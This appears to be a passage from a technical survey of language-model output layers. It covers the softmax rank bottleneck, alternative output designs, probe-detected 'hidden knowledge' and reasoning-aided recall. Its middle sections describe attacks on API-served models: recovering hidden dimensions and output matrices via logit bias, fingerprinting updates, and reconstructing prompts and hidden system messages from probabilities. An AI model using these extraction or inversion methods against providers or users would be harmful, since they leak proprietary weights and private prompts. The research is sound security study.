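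The model reproduced the frequencies almost perfectly for 20% of the strings, where the difference was at most 0.0056, but for many others the difference was large. To test whether the bottleneck was responsible, Izzo replaced the network with a freely adjustable vector for each string. Each vector had 2,560 numbers, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and he fitted the vectors and an output matrix directly to the frequencies. The result was much closer to the data than any trained model, including the one with 12 billion parameters.

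For these strings, an output layer of ordinary width could have expressed much better distributions, but the rest of the network didn't produce the hidden states needed. This contradicts the conjecture that natural language has too high a rank, at least for this sample. It is compatible with Godey and Artzi's account, in which the limit lies in learning, but equally with too little training, or with a network that generalises from similar contexts instead of memorising the count for each one.

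The sample is a weakness, because training involved about 300 billion predictions and the rank could grow as more contexts are added. Izzo replies that the sampled strings occur about 254 billion times in the data, but rank depends on how many different contexts there are, not on how often each occurs. He leaves open whether the result would hold for a larger sample. Long strings also tend to have only one continuation in the data, and two dimensions are enough for those.

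Izzo found that the models did surprisingly badly on frequent strings with high entropy. Zucchet and colleagues studied this pattern directly. They used a collection of simple stories to build an artificial language in which each word depends only on the previous two. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could measure a small transformer's errors exactly. Among contexts that were equally common in training, the error rose with the number of plausible next words. The model consistently gave some probability to words that never followed the context in the data, which is the kind of error that truncation aims to remove.

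A wider hidden state reduced the error in contexts with many plausible words but barely changed it in predictable ones. Training on the full true distribution, instead of one sampled word at a time, had a similar effect, so both the width of the output layer and the noise in the training data contribute to the errors. A larger network or longer training helped all contexts about equally.

When Zucchet and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter model on natural text, they had to use a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model as a stand-in for the true distribution. The smaller model's predictions again differed more from the larger model's in contexts with many plausible tokens. Because the larger model has errors of its own, this test shows only that the pattern appears in real models, not how large the errors are.

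### Other output layers

Yang and colleagues proposed averaging several distributions to escape the rank limit. Their mixture of softmaxes computes K hidden states for each context, turns each into a distribution, and takes a weighted average of the probabilities. In the three-token model, h = 3 gives "hot" 95%, and h = −3 gives "cold" 95%. Averaging the two distributions equally gives 47.6% for "cold", 4.7% for "warm" and 47.6% for "hot", which a single hidden state can't produce. Averaging the hidden states instead would give h = 0, and so a probability of one third for each token.

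On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, the mixture lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 54.44, with 22 million parameters instead of 24 million. On a much larger collection, it lowered perplexity by more than 5.6 points. The models were recurrent networks, an older design, with hidden states of a few hundred dimensions, so the gain may not be as large for models with thousands of dimensions.

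*Sigsoftmax* (2018) and *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) also proposed replacing or reshaping the softmax to raise the rank. Most developers still use the ordinary softmax. Godey and Artzi argue that such designs wouldn't solve the training problem, because the signal that returns to the hidden state has only d dimensions, whatever function turns d numbers into V logits.

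Two designs from 2026 depart further from the standard layer. *MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) gives each token a short sequence of ID numbers, such as 12, 40 and 56 for "cat". The model predicts the IDs one after another. A token's probability is the product of its IDs' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all real tokens sum to 1. The later predictions don't depend linearly on the hidden state, so the usual rank limit doesn't apply. With about 1 billion parameters, the design beat a standard model of the same size on eight of ten tests. On one that asks for the last word of a passage, it scored 35.78%, compared with 30.41% for the standard model. With about 100 million parameters, it beat the standard model on only five of the ten. The design also changes how the model processes its input, so these results don't isolate the effect of the output layer.

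Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, add a second output that points to an earlier position in the text and copies the token there. The final distribution is

p = (1 − λ) p(output layer) + λ p(copying),

where the model chooses λ at each step. About 60% of the tokens in one large training collection already appear earlier in the same stretch of 4,000 tokens, so copying is often useful. It also gives the training signal a path that doesn't pass through the narrow output layer.

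Their 1.7-billion-parameter models with ordinary attention reached the final loss of standard models 1.25 times as fast. Models that attend only to the most recent 256 tokens did so twice as fast. Average test scores rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The largest gains, 2.5 to 4 points, came on the same last-word test, where the answer often appears earlier in the passage.

Predictions also improved for tokens that the model didn't copy. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the benefit to the better training signal, but copying could also free other parts of the network for different work. Either way, the 1.25-fold speed-up is a more realistic guide than the factor of 16 to what current models might gain, although the second output bypasses only part of the bottleneck.

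### What the limits mean for generated text

The theorem proves that a model cannot produce some distributions, but the known examples of harm mostly involve narrow hidden states or small models. The limit hardly matters for greedy decoding, because two dimensions are enough in theory to rank any token first, and the search of public language models found no token that could not rank first.

The bottleneck also can't explain why models fail to choose at random. Zucchet and colleagues' result implies that a suitable output matrix needs at most 20 dimensions to give ten digits equal probability, and current models have thousands. The base version of OLMo 3 7B also chose digits far more evenly than the post-trained version, though their output layers have the same width.

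Sampling at full temperature is more exposed to errors from a narrow output layer because it draws from the whole distribution, including tokens for which Basri and Jacobs's result gives no guarantee. These errors could affect open-ended writing, where thousands of continuations are reasonable and the output layer has the most to represent. No one has yet measured how many of the bad tokens sampled from a current large model come from this bottleneck rather than from limited data or training.

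## Recovering hidden states and prompts from output probabilities

The output layer can't produce most distributions, but it preserves nearly all the information in the final hidden state. Anyone with the output matrix and a full next-token distribution can usually calculate the hidden state that produced it. Researchers have also reconstructed many prompts from the probabilities alone.

### From logits back to the hidden state

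Each logit gives one linear equation for h. A model with 4,096 hidden dimensions and 50,000 tokens therefore supplies 50,000 equations for 4,096 unknowns. They have only one solution if the output matrix W has full column rank, which means that any change to h changes at least one logit. The least-squares formula finds it:

h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz.

In the toy model of the tea drinker, WᵀW has the rows (3, −3) and (−3, 6), and Wᵀz is (3, 0), so the formula returns the original hidden state, (2, 1). If the observed logits contain small errors, the formula returns the h whose logits fit the observed logits best.

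Most services return probabilities, which determine the logits only up to an additive constant. The toy model's log-probabilities are its logits minus 2.44, but this constant cancels when we subtract one log-probability from another. "Tea" minus "ink" gives 2h₁ − h₂ = 3, and "coffee" minus "ink" gives h₁ = 2, so h is again (2, 1).

The constant matters only if some change to h raises every logit by the same amount. Suppose every token had a third weight equal to 1. The third number in h would then shift all the logits equally, so it couldn't be recovered from the probabilities, but it also wouldn't affect the choice of token.

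An outsider who doesn't know W can still recover h multiplied by an unknown matrix. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the log-probabilities of d + 1 tokens are enough to do this. The result keeps all the information in h as long as the chosen tokens' equations are independent. Some tokens have nearly identical weights, so the researchers used about 100 extra tokens.

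### What rounding and truncation remove

Rounding adds errors to the equations. With the toy probabilities rounded to two decimals (0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03), the same two subtractions give about (2.08, 1.10) instead of (2, 1). A real model has many more equations than unknowns, so these errors partly average out. But if a direction in h barely affects the logits, rounding can hide it completely.

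Truncation removes much more information. If a service returns only "tea" and "coffee" and rescales their probabilities, we learn only that h₁ − h₂ = 1. The hidden states (2, 1) and (3, 2) fit equally well. Similarly, the top five probabilities can't determine all 4,096 numbers in a hidden state.

Until 2024, users of some major services could get around this limit by adding a bias to chosen logits, which can push any token into the top five. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated that recovering one full distribution over 100,000 tokens this way would take 25,000 requests. Once they had collected enough full distributions to know which ones the output layer can produce, each new one would take only about 800 requests. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make such methods harder or more expensive.

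### Measuring a hidden state from outside

Outsiders can measure a model's number of hidden dimensions because the rank of its logits can't exceed that number. They collect logit vectors for many prompts and find the point where new vectors become weighted sums of earlier ones. Rounding keeps the sums from matching exactly, so researchers use singular values, which measure how much the logits vary in each independent direction. These values drop sharply where real variation ends and rounding error begins.

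Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Their estimate was within one of the true dimension for five models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 dimensions instead of 768 and concluded that the model effectively uses only 757. For less than $20, they also recovered the output matrices of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to an unknown linear transformation. The hidden states have 1,024 numbers in ada and 2,048 in babbage.

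For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, a power of two, and that corrupted outputs had raised the estimate. A forum post, *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs*, gives about even odds to 4,608, which divides up efficiently on a common type of GPU. That number is also within the measured range, so corrupted outputs aren't needed to explain the estimate.

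The set of logits that a model can produce also works as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues took logits from one saved version of a small Pythia model and found that they belonged to that version's set, but not to the sets of the versions saved just before and after it. If a service's logits change but stay within the same set, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or part of the network and kept the output matrix. Users who can obtain full distributions could detect some unannounced updates this way.

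The number of dimensions is only an upper limit on how many independent quantities the hidden state carries. Points on a circle span two dimensions, for example, but one angle is enough to specify each point. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) notes that the singular values can similarly overstate how many dimensions a hidden state's content has if an earlier part of the network passes its results through a narrow nonlinear step.

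### Reconstructing the prompt

The next-token distribution contains information about the whole prompt, including parts that hardly affect the next word. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym. Far from the replaced word, the likely next tokens barely changed, but the exact probabilities still differed, mostly among unlikely tokens.

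They then trained a second model, an inverter, to reconstruct prompts from these traces. Its training data came from a collection of 2.3 million instructions. For each instruction, the inverter received the probabilities that Llama 2 7B gave to all 32,000 possible next tokens. On new instructions from the same collection, it recovered 27% of the prompts word for word, or 23% for the chat version of the model. It had difficulty with names, and reconstructed a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize as one about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize.

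An inverter given a sampled reply instead of the probabilities recovered no prompts exactly, though it still got many individual words right. This gives an idea of how much information sampling discards.

Nazir and colleagues improved on this by giving their inverter the distributions from several steps of the reply. They first compressed each distribution to about as many numbers as the hidden state has. These are the percentages of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each method recovered exactly:

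| Method | Instructions similar to the training data | Code requests | Requests to an assistant, many of them toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, one distribution | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| A later method that uses only text | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| Nazir and colleagues, one distribution | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Nazir and colleagues, 16 distributions | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| Nazir and colleagues, 64 distributions | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

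The improvement comes from using more steps, since the compression gave no clear advantage with a single distribution. Models often repeat or paraphrase the prompt as they reply, so later distributions reveal prompt words that the first one doesn't. The sequence of distributions also shows which tokens greedy decoding chose, so the reply's text probably accounts for some of the gain.

An inverter given 32 distributions did worse on the newer Llama 3 Instruct, recovering 32.6% of instructions compared with 45.4% for Llama 2 Chat. Reconstructions of the hidden system messages that developers put before a user's prompt had little overlap with the originals (BLEU scores of 8 to 11 out of 100).

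These rates are only an indirect measure of how much information the probabilities contain. A better inverter might recover more, so failing to recover a word doesn't show that it left no trace. An inverter trained on millions of instructions can also get some words right from common phrasing alone, even if they left no trace.

The same caution applies to tests of sampling settings. Morris and colleagues found that top-k and top-p made prompts much harder to recover unless they kept almost the whole distribution. Changing the temperature from 1 also made recovery worse. Truncation removes information, but a temperature change only rescales the differences between log-probabilities, so anyone who knows the temperature can reverse it. Recovery was therefore probably worse at other temperatures because of the inverter's limits and rounding.

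### Why different prompts should give different hidden states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that no two prompts produce the same final hidden state. A function with this property is called injective. The proof has three main steps:

1. For any two prompts, the distance between their final hidden states is a smooth function of the model's weights (strictly, the squared distance is real-analytic). Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that it has no volume, like a line on a sheet of paper.
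2. For any two prompts, some choice of weights gives different hidden states, so the distance isn't zero for all weights. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same state.
3. A training step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it can't squash a region with volume onto the thin set. The result therefore still holds after any finite number of steps.

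The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, random starting weights, smooth activation functions and ordinary gradient descent. It fails if someone deliberately gives two tokens identical input vectors, and it doesn't cover models whose weights have been rounded to a few bits.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same hidden state. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' hidden states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added every possible token to each, and again found no matches among more than 343 billion pairs. They also found no matches in models with rounded weights.

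But computers store numbers with limited precision, so different prompts must sometimes share a hidden state if prompts can be long enough. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2 to the power of 65,536 values, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more prompts of 3,900 tokens than that. This doesn't contradict the tests, because nearly all of these prompts would be gibberish.

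Finding the prompt can be impractical even when every prompt has its own hidden state. Similarly, the product of two large prime numbers identifies both of them, but nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. If W has full column rank and no change to h shifts all logits equally, the theorem implies that a single exact distribution almost certainly identifies the prompt, but the inverters recovered only about a quarter of prompts from one distribution.

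Nikolaou and colleagues did recover prompts perfectly, but from much more information, the hidden states at every position. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so their algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state, then moves to the next position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials. Trying every possible prompt against the last hidden state alone could take about 10⁹⁴. The algorithm recovered all 100 of its 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds each. They leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

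### Generating text for one prompt from outputs on others

A single distribution describes only the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied how much structure the logits share across longer continuations in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They built a matrix in which each row is a "history", such as the start of a Wikipedia passage, and each column pairs a "future" (a piece of text to add) with a possible next token. Each entry is that token's logit after the history and future, minus the average logit at that point. To measure the rank, they used up to about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, with 50 likely tokens for each future.

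The width of the output layer puts no useful limit on the rank of this matrix. Each combination of history and future produces a new hidden state, and the output layer doesn't restrict how these states relate to one another, so the rank could grow exponentially with the length of the text.

Golowich and colleagues found that a low-rank matrix gave a good approximation. The singular values declined gradually rather than dropping to zero at some point, with the i-th value roughly proportional to i^(−α). For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, α was 0.536. When α is above 0.5, a fixed rank can keep the relative error below a chosen level however large the matrix becomes, while below 0.5 the required rank grows with the matrix. An untrained model had an α of 0.374, so the structure comes from training.

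A value just above the threshold is weak evidence of a practically small rank. If the pattern continued indefinitely, the error would shrink as r^(−0.036), where r is the rank, so halving the error would require a rank more than 200 million times as large. A direct comparison of next-token distributions provides better evidence. In that comparison, the approximation kept improving between ranks 5 and 500 and followed a similar pattern as the matrix grew. All the models were small, with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

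The structure also makes it possible to generate text for a target prompt without giving the model that prompt during generation. The researchers wrote the target prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for up to 40,000 other histories. To generate each token, they ran the model on those histories, each followed by the text generated so far, combined the logits with the same weights, and sampled from the result.

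This worked to some extent even when the other histories were nonsense made by shuffling tokens. For a prompt about a radio station in Oklahoma, one continuation described it as "locally owned by Quad Cities Radio". Another was garbled but still mentioned a radio station in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Over 15 tokens, the method stayed closer to the model's real distribution than the same model did when given only the last five tokens. When the researchers chose the weights using only the first next-token distribution, the text usually began well but soon stopped making sense.

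The information about the target prompt came from the weights, which the researchers calculated by running the model on that prompt followed by thousands of futures. They expect a different model could supply the weights, but haven't tested this. A follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), gives a method for learning a close copy of a low-rank model from approximate logits.

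### What the final hidden state can leave out

All of these methods work from the model's outputs, so they can reveal an earlier layer's results only if those results affect the outputs. Suppose a middle layer of the tea model holds (2, 1, 5), where the 5 means that the drinker is allergic to milk. If the remaining layers drop the third number because it doesn't help predict the next token, least squares will recover (2, 1) perfectly but reveal nothing about the allergy.

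The injectivity theorem doesn't remove this limit. If the prompt mentions the allergy, the final hidden state may still identify the prompt, and someone who recovered the prompt could rerun the model and inspect the middle layer. But the output layer can only multiply the final hidden state by a fixed matrix, so a fact that a probe could read from a middle layer can still have almost no effect on the probabilities.

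## Correct answers that a thousand samples did not contain

If a fact in a model's middle layers can have almost no effect on the output probabilities, a model could hold facts that it almost never states. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) calls this hidden knowledge. The researchers scored the same candidate answers with the model's token probabilities and with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

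### Ranking answers instead of judging statements

Earlier work with probes had hinted at this. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to detect false statements, and Burns and colleagues found directions in hidden states related to truth without using labelled examples. Orgad and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model sometimes encodes the correct answer while writing a wrong one. But in most such tests a probe classifies single statements, and Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe could succeed by detecting uncertainty, which might show that "BMW" is a doubtful answer without identifying the right one.

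Their definition therefore compares answers to the same question. It takes every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and applies a score S to both:

K = (number of pairs with S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (number of pairs).

K = 1 counts as perfect knowledge of the fact. A score is external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

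The researchers tried three external scores:

- Answer probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- Length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a long answer doesn't score lower just for being long.
- P(True) comes from a separate prompt, which shows the model the question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of the option "correct" when the only alternative is "incorrect".

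The internal score is the probe's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. In one case from the paper, the question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
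| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. By answer probability, "Volvo" ranks above every incorrect answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as a success.

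K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe gave even its highest-scoring answer, "Volvo", less than a 50% chance of being correct, and "BMW Group" was only 0.015 behind. So this case counts as "perfect knowledge" even though the probe, used as a yes-or-no classifier, would have rejected all six answers.

### Three models and four kinds of fact

Gekhman and colleagues took their questions from EntityQuestions, a collection based on the public database Wikidata. They chose four relations whose answers are specific and hard to guess: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a book's author and a musician's record label. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each.

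Each model gave one greedy answer per question and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. A larger model from another family, Qwen2.5 14B, compared the answers with the reference answer. The researchers checked 1,080 of its judgments by hand and estimated that it was over 99% accurate. Wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1, so even a low error rate could make a sizable share of the accepted answers wrong. For questions about manufacturers, the share was about 9%.

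On average, the reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of questions, and in those cases the researchers added it to the candidates. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions where every sample was correct, because computing K requires at least one wrong answer. Keeping those questions and setting K to 1 for all the scores would have made the relative gap between the scores slightly smaller.

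The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, they used the greedy answer as the correct example and a wrong answer sampled at temperature 2 as the incorrect one. The probe was a linear classifier that took as input the hidden state the model computed after reading a question and a candidate answer. They trained one probe per layer and used a separate set of questions to pick the best layer.

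The probe had a higher average K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. The average relative gap was 40%, such as a K of 0.70 compared with 0.50. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and its strong results for Llama explain that model's small gap.

A program could use the probe to choose among samples. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly, averaged over the three models:

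| Way of choosing an answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest answer probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| A correct sample whenever there is one | 44.3% |

The paper reports that the probe improves on greedy decoding by 12% in relative terms, or 2.5 percentage points. The gain over taking the most common answer is 1.7 points. The comparison leaves out P(True), which might have done better than answer probability. When the samples included a correct answer, the probe picked one only about half the time. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those correct samples were guesses.

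The 32.0% is an estimate of the accuracy the same probe could reach if sampling produced the missing answers. It cannot be achieved in practice, because it requires giving the program the right answer. The 8.3-point difference, about 40% of greedy decoding's accuracy, is the gain the probe missed because sampling did not produce those answers.

### What no hits in 1,000 draws implies

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. If the correct answers have a combined probability p, the chance of missing them in every draw is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when

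p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If a correct answer doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, we can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 0.3%, but not that it is zero. An answer with a probability of 0.1% would be missing from 1,000 samples 37% of the time, but 5,000 samples would almost certainly include it. If truncation removed the answer's first token, however, no number of samples would include it.

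With open models, researchers can also calculate an answer's probability directly. In a stricter count, Gekhman and colleagues included a question only if no sample was correct, the reference answer had a calculated probability below 1%, and the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. All three conditions held for 7.2% of questions.

Even the 9% figure covers only about one in six of the questions without a correct sample. For the rest, the models may not have stored the fact. Luck could explain some of the successes but is unlikely to explain most of them. A random ranking of one correct and four wrong answers would put the correct one first a fifth of the time, but most questions probably had far more candidates. The paper's totals for the spouse questions average over 200 different answers per question.

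Gekhman and colleagues contrast the probe with answer probability, which never gained a perfect ranking when they added the missing reference answer. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because an answer that didn't appear in 1,000 draws is very unlikely to be the most probable one.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

The probe has an advantage over a model that is answering a question, because it reads a hidden state computed after the model has processed the candidate answer. To produce "Volvo Buses", the model must give the name's first token enough probability using only the question, whereas recognising the answer only requires checking a name that is already in the input.

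A high probe score therefore doesn't show that the answer was present in the hidden state from which the model would have started to write it. The answer may never have reached the output layer, in which case neither that layer nor sampling lost it.

P(True) is a fairer comparison for the probe, since both involve reading the candidate answer. The 40% gap is between the probe and the best external score, which was always P(True), so it can't be explained by recognizing an answer being easier than producing one. The 9% figure is more ambiguous. If P(True) also ranked some of those unsampled answers first, the model could have identified them when asked, and its difficulty would be in producing them.

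Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found the same difference between recognising and producing in much larger models. They took facts from Wikipedia and asked about each in both directions. For example, a model may answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to say which famous band played its first gig there. When it had to produce the answer, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored if the question followed the direction of the original text, and 74% if the question was reversed. In a multiple-choice version, reversed questions were easier for nine of the 13 models and no harder for the other four.

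### How much the probe itself contributes

The probe learns from labelled answers, so some of its success might come from the labels. However, no test question appeared in the training set, and for the spouse questions, no one asked about in one set appeared as an answer in the other. Halving the training data made little difference. A linear classifier cannot learn from 2,000 training questions whom an unrelated person married, so facts of that kind must come from the model.

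The probe can still learn from labels how to combine signals, while P(True) was not trained and used one fixed prompt. A fairer test would train a classifier on the three external scores with the same labelled answers. The definition also requires the internal score to beat every external one, and the three tested are a small sample of the possible scores. Taken literally, this requirement is very strict. A full next-token distribution usually determines the final hidden state, so a program could recover that state from the distribution and apply a probe to it, and the result would count as an external score.

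Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how much depends on the external score. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the model answered YES every time, so it was right on exactly half. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random valid case higher than a random invalid one, so it is closely related to K.

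They then subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES. This margin, which needs no probe, had an AUC of 0.887. It was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for every conclusion, valid or not, so greedy decoding always wrote YES. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe had an AUC of 0.989 and the margin had an AUC of 0.980. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits.

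This explanation doesn't carry over directly to *Inside-Out*. Moving a cut-off changes yes-or-no answers but not rankings, and K already ranks answers by P(True), which depends on the same kind of margin. The logic problems also supply all the information needed in the prompt, whereas the factual questions test memory. But the same study also found that using arbitrary symbols as labels can reverse the ranking, which changing the cut-off can't fix. This may be relevant because the P(True) prompt in *Inside-Out* used the letters A and B. If Gemma handled those letters badly, its 57% gap would partly reflect a poor prompt.

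Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, also found information in a model's probabilities that was missing from its words. They trained a small model only on Classical Chinese, and its perplexity was 2.39 times as high on invented historical events as on real ones. Yet it wrote phrases such as "not known" less often for unfamiliar questions than for familiar ones. They call the perplexity difference internal knowledge, but *Inside-Out* would class perplexity as an external score because it is computed from token probabilities.

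A probe may also pick up features visible in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing a probe with a selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line. Each chose one of four finished answers to each question. On 39 questions with both correct and incorrect answers, the probe chose correctly 34 times and the surface selector 35 times. When every answer had a readable format, the probe was right on 27 of 32 questions and the surface selector on 24, a difference too small to be conclusive. Such features should matter less for the short names in *Inside-Out*, but a text-only baseline would settle the question.

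The probe may also be detecting something general, such as how plausible an answer is or how easy the question is, rather than what this particular model knows. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this by training probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A probe on another model's hidden states did about as well as one on the model's own in mathematics, and for two of the three models on factual questions. The models agreed about 80% of the time on which factual questions they got right, so one model's chance of success was a good guide to another's.

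When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This supports the idea that hidden states hold some factual information specific to the model. The result doesn't test *Inside-Out* directly, because the probes' inputs did not include a candidate answer. Running the *Inside-Out* candidates through a different model and training a probe on its hidden states would be a closer test.

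Evidence also suggests that probes detect recall more than truth. According to Ashuach and colleagues, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when a model retrieves a wrong fact, its hidden states look the same as when it answers correctly. If so, a probe might miss errors that come from a strong but mistaken association.

### Larger models and reasoning

Gekhman and colleagues limited their study to small models because of the cost. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts. They had no access to hidden states, so they tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the name it had to supply. They counted the fact as stored if the model usually completed the passage correctly or answered a question placed after it.

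The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 26% to 34% of them directly, without reasoning. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. For the most visited pages, it had stored 99.5% of the facts and could directly recall 84.6% of those.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed at least one of two tests, but it counted as recalled only if the model answered all four questions about it correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all four right only 66% of the time. But this doesn't easily explain the differences between rare and common facts. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparent hidden knowledge may be knowledge that the right prompt can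 bring out. In *Inside-Out*'s terms, their passages act as better prompts, not as evidence from hidden states.

Reasoning can also help a model reach such facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They drew up to 100 samples per question, using the same four relations as before and a second set of factual questions. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one correct sample for every model, and in some cases nearly doubled it. They describe the extra answers as effectively unreachable without reasoning, but finding no correct answer in 100 samples only shows that its probability is below about 3%, a much weaker limit than 1,000 samples would give.

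Most of these questions need no chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. It helps partly by giving the model extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on the four relations still rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Related facts also make the correct answer more likely. Without reasoning, the model answered incorrectly when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly after listing the kings in order. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers put the facts from its earlier reasoning in the prompt, leaving out the one that gave the answer away.

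So a model may still reach an answer that it is very unlikely to give at once, because some reasoning traces make that answer much more likely. Recalling false facts can also lead the model to a wrong answer. On the same four relations, 71.1% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of traces with at least one false fact. Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question.

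Neither study of larger models used a probe, so we don't know whether reasoning recovers the same answers that the probe identified in *Inside-Out*. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't produce their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can train them to recall stored facts more often.

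## Feeding back the distribution instead of one sampled token

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and at each step the program replaces the output distribution with a single sampled token. Several research groups have tried to feed more of the distribution, or the hidden state used to compute it, back into the network. If sampling discards useful information, these methods should make models reason better.

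### What passes from one step to the next

With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, a sampled token carries at most log₂ 131,072 = 17 bits. A final hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. By this measure, sampling discards almost all of the bits, although later steps may not need most of them.

Information passes between steps through both the sampled token and the key-value cache, which stores vectors from every layer at earlier positions. Attention at later positions reads these vectors, and sampling a token doesn't erase them.

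The cache passes results only upwards, because attention in each layer reads what the layer below produced at earlier positions. Suppose layer 60 of a 64-layer model computes that x = 7. At later positions, only layers 61 to 64 can use this result. If the model writes "7", the result enters layer 1 at the next position, and all 64 layers can use it.

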